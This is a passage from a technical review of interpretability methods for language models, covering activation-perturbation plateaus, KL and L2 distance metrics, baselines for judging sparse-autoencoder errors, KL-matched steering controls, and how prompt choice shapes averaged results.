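Most evidence on the source of plateaus points to the MLP blocks. In later experiments on GPT-2 large, researchers interpolated between two prompts while holding the output of one type of block at its average over the interpolation. Fixing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely, while fixing the attention outputs made little difference. A version of the model without layer normalisation had almost the same plateaus as the original. Each additional layer between the intervention and the measurement made the flat parts flatter and the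 jump steeper, and the MLPs' Jacobians spiked at the jump. J can therefore be small at the starting point and much larger a short distance away, and no calculation at the starting point alone can reveal the jump.

Finlayson and colleagues also attribute the effect mainly to MLP blocks. In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, they found barriers between pairs of natural activations, where the layers pull nearby vectors apart. Synthetic vectors with statistics similar to those of natural activations mostly had no barriers between them. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving only the activation of the first response token across a barrier made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

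### Do plateaus show error correction?

Heimersheim and Mendel looked for plateaus because of a theory about superposition, the idea that models represent more features than they have dimensions. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so each active feature produces small spurious components along others. A model that computes with such features needs to suppress these components while preserving real signals. This error correction would produce plateaus and make the model more sensitive to feature directions than to mixtures of them.

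Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested the second prediction on six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Aya Expanse and Yi 1.5. They rotated the last token's vector at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far this moved the vector at the second-to-last layer, in L2 distance. For each direction, they took the median distance over 30 short web-text prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this median crosses a threshold.

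They found this angle for pairs of directions and for mixtures of each pair. For a mixture that makes an angle φ with the first direction, they fitted

( sin θ cos φ / sin θ₁ )ᵖ + ( sin θ sin φ / sin θ₂ )ᵖ = 1

where θ is the plateau-breaking angle of the mixture, θ₁ and θ₂ are those of the two pure directions, and the exponent p (not a probability here) is the quantity of interest. If p is 2, the boundary is an ellipse and the model treats mixtures no differently from pure directions. If p is above 2, the experimenter has to push a mixture further. The small-change formula for KL is itself a quadratic form, which corresponds to p = 2, so an exponent above 2 cannot come from that formula.

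In Gemma 2 9B, the candidate feature directions had exponents above 2 and the controls had exponents close to 2:

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasts between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions found by searching for large downstream effects (MELBO) | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
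| Differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Directions of greatest variance (PCA) | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for contrastive directions held in all six models, and when the researchers changed the layer, used KL instead of L2 distance, or added the direction instead of rotating. As they turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The evidence for MELBO directions is weaker, since their interval almost reaches 2 and overlaps the interval for random differences.

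The effect is also small. With two equally sensitive directions and the median contrastive exponent of 2.3, the sine of the plateau-breaking angle is only about 5% larger for an even mixture than for either pure direction, compared with 41% if the thresholds were completely independent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imperfect directions lower the exponent. In a toy network whose true features they knew, the exponent p was 3 to 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tilted the directions to a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with those features.

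Individual directions differed far more in sensitivity than mixtures did. Measured by KL, the most responsive direction was up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. The researchers had planned to use one threshold for all directions, but the least responsive never reached it and the most responsive crossed it almost immediately, so they had to set a separate threshold for each pair.

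These results do not prove that plateaus are a sign of error correction. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's report argued that any model that behaves correctly should have them. Many slightly different inputs should produce the same answer, so a good model has to tolerate small variations around real activations, but training does not require this around unnatural ones. Most random directions are also nearly perpendicular to the few directions the model reads, so they have little effect. Heimersheim agreed that the results do not point specifically to superposition but replied that some kind of error correction still has to explain them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim concede that plateaus may reflect a general learned robustness, or a mechanism that returns stray activations to the region that real text occupies. Their finding about p does not depend on which explanation is right.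 In preliminary experiments, they also found that searching for directions with a high p does not by itself recover features.

### KL and late-layer distance find the jump in different places

Some of the flatness in a KL curve comes from KL itself. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that KL follows a step-like curve even when they perturb the vector just before the unembedding, where no later layers can correct the change. They suspected that the logarithm or the softmax causes this. A simpler explanation, based on the small-change formula, is that KL initially grows with the square of the change in the logits, so it looks flat near zero even when the logits move at a constant rate. L2 distance does not have this flat start.

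KL cannot fully explain the jumps, because they also appear in L2 distance. Moreover, the difference between random directions and directions towards real activations disappeared when researchers perturbed GPT-2's last layer instead of an early one.

Giglemiani and colleagues compared where L2 distance and KL rise most steeply as an intervention gets stronger. In GPT-2 small, they pushed early-layer activations, whose typical length is about 56, towards 1,000 real and 1,000 random targets. For real targets, the steepest point came at an average push length of 20.6 for L2 distance and 22.8 for KL. For random targets, drawn to match the mean and covariance of real activations, the averages were 26.2 and 29.3. The researchers suggest that the model's output distribution is more robust to noise than its final-layer activations. But squaring alone would also cause a delay, because if a distance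 s rises in an S-shape, s² is still getting steeper where s is steepest. The later jump in KL is therefore weak evidence of extra robustness.

Under both metrics, the jump comes earlier for real targets than for random ones. Its exact location depends on the metric, so a study that reports the location needs to name the metric used. Plotting the square root of KL removes most of the artificial flatness and makes the two curves easier to compare.

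### Reporting the whole curve

Suppose direction A follows the quadratic rule, with KLs of 0.01, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64 nats at strengths 1, 2, 4 and 8. Direction B begins on a plateau and then jumps, with KLs of 0.002, 0.008, 0.5 and 3 nats at the same strengths. A's KL is five times B's at strength 2, but B's is about three times A's at strength 4. A paper that tested only one strength could therefore rank either direction higher, depending on the strength used.

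Real curves show the same problem. Giglemiani and colleagues also pushed activations towards synthetic targets built from SAE features about as common as those in the original activation. The L2 curve was steepest at an average push of 24.8 for these targets and 26.2 for random ones, so by this measure the model was more sensitive to the synthetic targets. The order reversed when they measured where the curve first departed from a straight line, which was at 16.5 for synthetic targets and 14.9 for random ones. The researchers think that the synthetic targets produce a steeper initial slope, so the slope can change more before the change counts as a departure.

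A single strength also suits some tokens better than others. Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese by adding a vector at layer 16. At the best fixed strength, the model's top choice was still a non-Chinese token in 11.2% of 10,000 held-out Wikipedia positions. Choosing the strength separately for each token, so that the vector landed in the middle of the neighbouring stable region, lowered this to 10.6%. On other web text, it lowered the rate from 8.2% to 6.6%. These gains are small, but choosing the best strength for each token in hindsight cut the failures to about 4% on both sets, so much of the remaining failure was due to the choice of strength.

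Averaging over prompts hides differences in the strength at which the KL jumps. If it jumps at strength 3 on one prompt and at strength 6 on another, the mean curve has two smaller steps. Over hundreds of prompts, the mean becomes a smooth slope, unlike any individual curve. A plot should therefore show some individual curves, or the spread of the strengths at which they jump, as well as the mean and its uncertainty over prompts.

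The strengths tested should range from small values, where doubling α quadruples the KL, to values beyond the jump. Expressing strength as an angle or as a fraction of the activation's length makes it easier to compare layers and models. A useful summary is the strength at which the KL reaches a fixed value, such as the 0.5 nats that Heimersheim and Mendel used, although the KL may never get that high for weak directions.

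The curve can also help choose the strength of an intervention. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tried to make Gemma 2 2B swap one answer, such as a state capital, for another by suppressing some features and amplifying others. When the default strength failed, they tried a coarse grid of strengths. If none of those worked, they computed the KL at each one and searched inside the interval where it rose most steeply, because steering usually takes effect abruptly.

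## Which perturbation to compare against

A strength curve describes a single direction, so it can't show whether 0.1 nats is a lot for a perturbation of a given size. Almost any other perturbation of that size might have had the same effect. Researchers therefore repeat the measurement with a control perturbation. The choice of control can change the conclusion, as it did in a 2024 dispute over sparse autoencoders.

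### The dispute over SAE errors

Substituting SAE(h) for h moves the residual-stream vector by some distance ε. In *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Gurnee (2024) tested whether this move disturbs the model more than a random move of the same length. Gurnee ran GPT-2 small on 2 million tokens of text and replaced h at every token, one layer at a time, once with SAE(h) and once with a random point at distance ε from h.

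In the residual stream, the SAE's output produced 2.2 to 4.5 times the KL of the random point, depending on the layer, and two to four times the increase in loss. SAE training rewards a small ε, so the result suggested that SAEs get close to the original activation but miss it in an unusually harmful direction. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the KL ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations for the SAE's higher KL. The first was that SAE outputs tend to be shorter than the originals. Shrinking h to the SAE output's length without changing its direction produced almost no KL, so the harm came from the direction of the error. The second was that SAE errors add up across tokens because they may be similar at each one, while random vectors are unrelated. When Gurnee altered only one token per passage, KL fell for every perturbation, but at that token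 the SAE's KL was still more than twice the random vector's.

The gap in KL between SAE outputs and random points varied a great deal between tokens. For some tokens, Gurnee compared the SAE's output with 500 random points at the same distance from the original activation. Many SAE outputs produced about the same KL as the average random point, and many others produced a far higher KL.

Some readers thought the gap between SAE errors and random vectors might count in favour of SAEs. If an SAE has found the directions that later layers use, its small errors fall along those directions, whereas a random vector mostly misses them. But then nearly every SAE output should produce an unusually large KL, and many did not. Others suspected that the comparison was unfair. Gurnee had already noted that a random vector may be a bad control because real activations don't spread evenly in all directions.

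### Five baselines

Lee and Heimersheim tested that suspicion later in 2024. They perturbed GPT-2 small's layer 6 activations along five kinds of random direction, using the design described earlier, with about 2 million tokens and a perturbation at every token position. The perturbations ranged in length from 0 to 101, compared with an average distance of about 82 between two real activations at that layer.

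Three kinds of random vector go into the definitions:

- z has independent, normally distributed coordinates, so it points in every direction with equal probability.
- g comes from a multivariate normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations.
- r is a real activation, picked at random from the 2 million tokens.

The experimenter rescales each direction below to length 1 and multiplies it by the strength α.

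| Baseline | Direction before rescaling | Subtracts the original activation h? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | z | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | g − h | Yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | g₁ − g₂ | No |
| Real difference | r − h | Yes |
| Real mixture | r₁ − r₂ | No |

Lindsey and Gurnee had used isotropic vectors, and Heimersheim and Mendel had used the two difference directions in their work on plateaus, but the two mixtures were new.

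Both difference directions produced higher KL divergence than the corresponding mixtures, and the covariance-matched mixture produced much more than isotropic vectors. The two mixtures produced nearly equal KL. Lee and Heimersheim repeated this comparison on 15 million tokens and got the same result.

### Why isotropic vectors are weak controls

On real text, a model's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Later layers probably respond little to the directions with hardly any variation, and much of an isotropic vector's length lies along them.

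The small-change formula makes this precise. Write M for its sensitivity matrix Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J, Σ for the covariance of the activations, and n for the number of dimensions. The average KL over random directions, given earlier, and its counterpart for the mixture are

isotropic: KL ≈ ½ α² tr(M) / n

covariance-matched mixture: KL ≈ ½ α² tr(MΣ) / tr(Σ)

where tr is the trace. The isotropic formula averages the model's sensitivity over all dimensions equally. The mixture formula gives more weight to the dimensions along which activations vary most. If the model is also most sensitive there, the mixture has the larger KL.

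Gurnee imagined an activation space with 1,000 dimensions in which real activations occupy only 500 and the model mostly ignores the rest. Half of a random vector's squared length would then fall in the ignored dimensions, so its KL would be about half that of an equally long vector confined to the other 500. By the same reasoning, a KL ratio of 2.2 would arise in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, if about 350 of them mattered equally, and a ratio of 4.5 if about 170 did. Real sensitivity falls off gradually across dimensions, but a gap as large as Gurnee's could still arise without anything unusual about the SAE.

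King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's uncertainty about the next token depends on how sharply its activations change direction from one token to the next. They compared perturbations of equal length from five families: the whole space, a random plane, the plane in which activations vary most, a plane fitted to the passage's own path, and the plane of that path's last two steps. They included the third family because a difference between the first and last could mean only that the model responds to directions that real activations use. Only perturbations aligned with the passage's own path reliably changed the uncertainty, which they measured as entropy instead of KL.

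### Why subtracting the original activation inflates KL

Moving from h towards another activation g does two things at once. Let c be the fraction of the distance covered. Then

h′ = (1 − c)h + cg

so the step adds some of g and also removes a fraction c of h. At a strength of 40, about halfway to a typical second activation, half of the original vector is gone. That half carried information about the passage that the model was using to predict the next token. On average, subtracting h accounts for half of the squared length of g − h, measured from the mean activation.

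A mixture leaves h intact:

h′ = h + c(g₁ − g₂)

The perturbation adds an unrelated mix of activity to the information already in the model. Lee and Heimersheim connect the difference to Lindsey's finding that removing an active feature changes the output much more than doubling it.

Mixtures also make sense if activations are sums of feature directions, because subtracting one real activation from another cancels the constant part and leaves a combination of features. Some of those features have negative coefficients, which probably have no meaning in the model, so even a mixture of real activations imitates natural variation imperfectly.

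The new baselines also led to Heimersheim's later doubts about the greater effect of pushes towards real activations. Lee and Heimersheim reproduced that effect with the difference directions, but it almost vanished with the mixtures, so they attributed it partly to the subtraction of h. Subtraction can't be the whole explanation, because both difference directions include it. In their data, real activations have a clearly greater effect than synthetic ones only when the push also subtracts h.

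### What remained of the gap

Using these baselines, Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's experiment and confirmed that SAE outputs disturb GPT-2 small much more than isotropic points at the same distance. But when they moved the same distance along a mixture direction, the average KL was generally close to the SAE's. At layer 6, SAEs with different numbers of active features all had nearly the same KL as the covariance-matched mixture.

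In Lee and Heimersheim's longer write-up, the SAE's KL is higher than the covariance-matched mixture's at some layers and lower at others. They did not know whether this variation came from the baseline, the SAEs or the layers themselves. They relied mostly on mean KLs. In the individual curves they examined, mixtures still generally had more effect than isotropic vectors, but the pattern was less clear than in the means.

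The two results are compatible. An SAE's error changes the next-token distribution more than a perturbation in an arbitrary direction does, and about as much as a typical perturbation in the directions that activations use. Mixtures are the better baseline for judging whether the error is abnormal, because we should expect an SAE's errors to lie in directions that activations use.

Even so, a mixture does not perfectly match an SAE error. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector, whereas the mixtures are unrelated to the activation they perturb. A stricter control would preserve that relationship as well as the overall covariance, and might give a different ratio.

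The choice of baseline also affects whether SAE features look important. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along features that were not active in the passage. Every kind of SAE feature had more effect than isotropic vectors, but compared with the covariance-matched mixture, some had more effect and some less. Comparing only with isotropic vectors would therefore suggest that all the SAEs had found directions the model uses. Features from SAEs with fewer active features per token had larger effects, but possibly only because their directions are closer to those along which activations vary most.

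An SAE whose error looks ordinary may still not have found the model's real features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features, where they explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. On real activations, baselines with random feature directions or random activation patterns matched trained SAEs on interpretability.

### Matching on KL instead of length

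All the controls so far have the same length as the perturbation under study. Length is a poor measure of how strong an intervention is, though matching it is reasonable when asking how sensitive the model is. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) removed a small component from steering vectors, leaving their length within 3% of the original and their direction almost unchanged (cosine above 0.974). The curvature of the model's behavioural loss along the vector, which measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes, fell by a median factor of 4 and a maximum factor of 12.

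Researchers who want to know whether a steering vector does something specific can instead scale every direction until it produces the same KL. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain the reason with the small-change formula. Let κ be the chosen KL and s a score for the behaviour of interest, such as the logit difference between two answers. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The formula KL ≈ ½ α² dᵀMd gives the strength needed to reach κ, which is α = √(2κ / dᵀMd).
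2. For a small push, the score changes by about α times its slope along d, which is d · ∇s.
3. Substituting the first result into the second gives

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (d · ∇s) / √(dᵀMd)

The fraction is the direction's effect on the behaviour per unit of general disturbance. When κ is fixed, only this fraction differs between directions. Matching directions on length instead lets dᵀMd vary, so one direction can have a larger effect on the behaviour just because it disturbs the model more.

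The ranking can reverse, for example, if direction A has dᵀMd = 0.04 and a slope of 0.2, and direction B has dᵀMd = 0.0004 and a slope of 0.04.

| | Strength of A | Strength of B | KL of A | KL of B | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Same KL | 1 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

At equal length, A changes the behaviour five times as much as B. At equal KL, B changes it twice as much as A.

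Luo and colleagues applied this to Qwen3-14B and a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They built the vector from the average difference between activations for contrasting answers. They then adjusted the strength of every direction, real or random, until its KL was between 0.09 and 0.11 nats, measured over 16 tokens on neutral prompts unrelated to sycophancy. They did not look at the sycophancy scores while choosing strengths.

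The steering vector shifted the logit difference between the two answers by 4.23. Luo and colleagues compared it with 320 directions from each of three families:

| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Directions that beat the steering vector | Spread of cosines with the steering vector (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 |
| Random within the eight directions of greatest variance | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 |
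| Same construction with randomly flipped signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 |

No isotropic vector came close to matching the steering vector's effect, but their average effect was 1.12, or 26.5% of the steering vector's. An average random disturbance of this size would therefore produce about a quarter of the apparent steering effect. The rest depends on direction, since the reversed steering vector shifted the score by −3.90.

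The third family is a less strict control than it looks because some of its vectors are close copies of the steering vector. Luo and colleagues randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, which should cancel whatever the pairs have in common. This shortens the average, but rescaling restores its length, and the result often still points along the steering vector or directly against it. A quarter of these controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the steering vector, and the four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

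Luo and colleagues required the steering vector to beat all three families, both on average and on the items that responded worst. It did not beat the sign-flipped family on average, and it did not beat any family on the worst items. They don't read this as proof that the vector is unspecific, because they never established how well the worst-item test can detect a real effect. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the steering vector had 73% of its effect, so many different directions would be mistaken for a sycophancy vector. All of these figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

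KL matching can also be difficult. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which tested whether models can report changes to their own activations, scaled a random direction to match the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the main intervention. The match was close in Qwen2.5-7B (0.231 against a target of 0.234), but in Mistral-7B the control overshot its target by 40% (0.080 against 0.057). The Mistral comparison therefore tested whether the model could tell the intervention from a larger disturbance rather than an equal one. Neither model told the two apart, but readers can interpret that result only because the paper reported the achieved divergences as well as the targets.

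### KL as a side-effect budget

The same method can rank directions by how much they change the intended behaviour for a fixed amount of side effect. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used it in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* to test whether the direction that best detects a concept in a model's activations is also the best for steering. They built a series of directions ranging from a good detector, or probe, to the difference between the average activations for two classes of text, such as true and false answers.

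Sadeghi and Becker steered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models along each direction at six strengths and measured the KL after 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. For each model and concept, they set the budget to the KL that the mean difference produced at a modest fixed strength. These budgets ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats. Few directions hit the budget exactly at a tested strength, so they estimated the steering effect at the budget by interpolating linearly between the two nearest strengths. They interpolated in the square root of KL because it grows roughly in proportion to strength.

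For truthfulness, the best probe had 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect at the same KL. For sentiment, a direction between the probe and the mean difference steered 27–56% better than the mean difference. When the probe and the steering used the same texts, that advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

Perturbations of the same length would not have worked for all three models, because activations at the chosen layer have a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker set strength as a fraction of the activation's length, but the fraction they used for Llama and Qwen still produced about 100 times as much KL in Gemma.

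They also steered the models towards saying they don't know an answer. On questions where the model was wrong and its answers were inconsistent, steering raised abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A random direction with the same KL raised them by 7, 9 and 1 points, so some of these answers change under almost any perturbation, but the steering vector has a much larger effect.

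Other researchers let KL vary and report it as a result. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) found that a method it calls dual steering produced a lower KL on tokens unrelated to the target concept than ordinary steering did. Such a comparison is fair only at steering strengths where both methods have moved the target concept equally far.

### What each design can prove

Comparing perturbations of the same length tests whether the model is more sensitive to one direction than to another. If an SAE's error produces three times the KL of a control of the same length, the model is more sensitive to the error's direction, at least at that length. But a direction that disrupts everything the model does will also produce a high KL, so the result doesn't show that the direction represents a particular concept.

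Matching two perturbations on KL tests whether disturbances of the same size affect the model in different ways. Because the experimenter has made the KLs equal, comparing them can't show that the model is more sensitive to one perturbation than the other. Evidence of a difference has to come from something else, such as a behaviour score, the particular tokens that gained probability, or the generated text.

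When interventions are matched on KL, the strengths needed to reach the budget still show how sensitive the model is to each direction. Sadeghi and Becker could move activations 1.3 to 1.5 times as far along their truthfulness and sentiment probes as along the mean difference before reaching the same KL. By the small-change formula, the probes would have had only about 44–59% of the mean difference's KL at equal length. A paper that matches on KL should therefore also report the strengths, so that readers can compare directions at both equal KL and equal length from one experiment.

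In the SAE dispute, a KL-matched experiment would lengthen the isotropic vector until it produced the same KL as the SAE error. If KL grows with the square of length, closing a 4.5-fold gap requires a vector about 2.1 times as long. The experiment could then show whether the two perturbations lower the probability of the same tokens, but it could not have revealed the gap Gurnee found, because it sets the two KLs equal.

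Lengthening a control may push the activation off its plateau and into a region that ordinary text never reaches. Any difference in behaviour could then come from that shift instead of from the concept. A match at one KL is also weak evidence about other strengths, so Luo and colleagues describe their matched KL as an operating point, not a dose. Sadeghi and Becker checked budgets from a quarter to four times their own. At every budget, for most models and concepts, the best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

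The match in KL also holds only for the texts on which the experimenter measured it. Two directions with equal KL on Wikipedia sentences may disturb the model very differently on the questions used to test its behaviour.

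## How the choice of prompts changes the result

A KL value belongs to an intervention and a text together, and what papers report is an average over a prompt set D:

KL(D) = average, over the texts x in D, of KL(base on x || perturbed on x)

So an intervention has no single KL, only a KL for a given prompt set, just as average height depends on whose heights go into it. If D mixes several kinds of text, with shares w₁, w₂ and so on, and the intervention has mean KLs of K₁, K₂ and so on for each kind, then

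KL(D) = w₁K₁ + w₂K₂ + …

The model and the intervention determine the K values, but the experimenter determines the shares by choosing the texts.

The same problem affects ordinary benchmarks. An average score treats the test prompts as a random sample from some real population. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, point out that they rarely are, and that the right population depends on the use case. Reweighting the prompts of major benchmarks changed scores by up to 10% and moved models by up to five places in a ranking of 14.

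### Equal means, different behaviour

Suppose intervention A shifts the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of 0.02 nats on every prompt. Intervention B shifts it by 2 nats on one prompt in 100 and has no effect on the other 99.

| Summary over prompts | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean KL | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Median | 0.02 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 0.02 | 0 |
| 99.5th percentile | 0.02 | 2 |
| Share of prompts above 0.1 nats | 0% | 1% |

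Intervention A has a KL of at most 0.02 nats on every prompt, so by Pinsker's inequality it cannot change the probability of any set of tokens by more than 10 percentage points. It also cannot change the greedy choice where the base model gives its top token a probability above about 0.6. Intervention B has no effect on most prompts, but on the rest its KL is 2 nats, which is roughly the KL when an answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.08. Someone using the model with B will occasionally get a completely different answer.

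B looks gentler by the median and the 95th percentile, but even the 95th percentile misses shifts that occur on fewer than 5% of prompts. The share of prompts whose KL exceeds a threshold measures rare shifts more directly, provided the experimenter fixes the threshold before seeing the results. One reasonable choice is 0.37 nats, the minimum KL that can change the greedy choice when the base run gives its top token a probability of 0.9.

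None of these summaries helps if the sample contains no affected prompt. For B, this happens in 37% of random samples of 100 prompts, and the measured KL and its standard error are then both exactly zero. A sample needs about 300 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected prompt.

Measured effects vary between prompts, though usually less than B's effect, which has a standard deviation ten times its mean. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, even though the prompts came from a single generator. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that the hand-made circuit for the John-and-Mary task reproduces the model's behaviour on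 average but not on many single prompts. The gap between the upper and lower quartiles was as large as 50%.

Some extreme values arise because the score divides by a number close to zero. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, most prompts from one template had low error scores, but one reached about 20. The score divides the circuit's error by the size of the full model's effect, which is close to zero on some prompts. Raw KL has no such divisor, but a normalised score such as 1 − KL/KL(cut) does. Take two prompts with a KL of 0.05 nats each, and let KL(cut) be 4 nats for the first and 0.01 for the second. The scores are 0.99 and −4, which average to −1.5. Summing the KLs and the KL(cut)s across prompts before dividing gives 0.98. The paper recommends summing before dividing for its own score.

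Raw KL can still fail numerically. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports infinite KLs for Pythia-160M, because some probabilities were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. A single prompt with infinite KL makes the whole mean infinite. Computing KL directly from log-probabilities avoids this.

### Features that are not active

Removing an SAE feature subtracts zd from the residual stream, where z is the feature's coefficient and d is its direction. If the feature is inactive, z is zero, so the intervention changes nothing and the KL is zero. The mean KL over ordinary text is therefore the share of texts where the feature is active multiplied by the mean KL on those texts.

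If a feature is active on 1% of texts and removing it produces a KL of 0.5 nats on those texts, its mean KL over all texts is 0.005 nats. If another feature is active on 20% of texts and removing it produces 0.05 nats on those, its mean is 0.01 nats. The second feature has the higher mean, although removing the first has ten times the effect on the texts where it is active.

Sparse autoencoder features are normally active on few prompts. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, sampled 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. On 2,048 Wikipedia passages of 48 tokens, the average feature was active at the last token in 0.9% to 1.7% of passages, depending on the model. Duan had already excluded features that were almost never or almost always active.

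For the steering measurements, Duan built a separate prompt set for each feature, combining the passages that activated it most strongly, random passages, and passages where it was weak or inactive. If a third of the passages activate a feature rather than 1%, the mean KL from removing it is more than 30 times as large. Both means are correct, but the larger describes the feature's role where it is active, and the smaller describes how much ordinary text depends on it.

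Duan added a feature's direction, which changes the vector on every passage, whether or not the feature is active. Duan added a fixed amount because setting the feature to a fixed value would weaken it where it was already strong and strengthen it elsewhere.

The same addition changed the logits differently on different passages. Duan measured this with the absolute cosine between each passage's logit change and the average logit change. On fresh passages, the mean was 0.8 to 0.9 in Pythia, 0.5 to 0.6 in GPT-2, and only about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama. With the sign included, Gemma's mean was 0.1 or less, so on many passages the addition pushed the logits against the average direction. The cosine is an imperfect measure because it includes any shift common to all tokens, which doesn't affect the probabilities. Still, the low values for Gemma and Llama, the two larger models, suggest that their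 mean KL averages over quite different changes.

### Texts that never call up the behaviour

An intervention can also change behaviour that the test prompts don't elicit. A ten-token fragment of web text contains no question to answer or request to decline, so the KL measured on it mostly reflects changes in the probabilities of ordinary continuations. A vector that makes the model overconfident in its answers might produce only a small KL on such text.

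Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, designed their prompts to address this problem. They steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards about 50 behaviours each, such as conciseness or initiative, and had another language model score the generated text from 1 to 4 on 67 behaviours. They used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a document, upset users, creative writing, and requests on the border of being harmful.

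Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007. Repeating the analysis on two separate subsets of the prompts gave results with a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the model. The broad pattern was stable, but the exact size of an effect still depended on which prompts were used.

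Averaging the results over all 96 prompts can dilute a side effect confined to one set of them. A change of 0.6 points on the borderline requests alone becomes 0.1 in the average, which is no larger than the smallest effect the design could detect (0.10 to 0.12). A varied prompt set can bring out more behaviours, but an effect may be visible only when the results for each kind of prompt are reported separately.

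### Wording that changes the computation

Rewording a prompt can change the KL even if the meaning stays the same. One reason is that the model may be more confident after one wording than another, so the same shift in the logits produces a smaller KL.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, put 500 questions from each of several datasets into 12 templates with the same meaning and ran the resulting prompts through small Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen and Llama models. The template usually influenced the logits more than the question did. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the internal vectors for two wordings of a question grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. An intervention in a late layer therefore acts on quite different vectors for the two wordings.

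A model may also use different components for different wordings of a prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small makes a verb agree with its subject. The circuits fell into two groups by template, overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. So patching a component from one group's circuit could produce a large KL on some templates and almost none on others.

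In one case, the effect reversed. The researchers took the circuit found on "The senators like to watch television shows and" and tested it on "The teachers the parent", a fragment whose next verb should agree with "parent". The right verb forms were 12 percentage points more likely than the wrong ones in the full model, but 22 points less likely with only the first prompt's circuit active. This is one unusual pair of prompts, so it shows only that such reversals can happen.

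Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested the same idea more widely. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant on 600 prompts, and checked whether it also worked on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. A circuit failed only if it did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than they expected from resampling the prompts.

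In 136 comparisons between pairs of prompt variants across three models, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in 43 cases, only one circuit did in 86, and neither did in 7. Some variants change more than the wording, however. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box, and the model names the contents of one box. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the model's behaviour. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, every circuit transferred.

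A circuit can score well on average over a mix of prompts even when the model uses separate mechanisms for them. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task and extracted one circuit from the mixture. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, about as well as or better than the circuits found on each task alone. But the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit only 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had combined parts of both, which could not be seen from its score.

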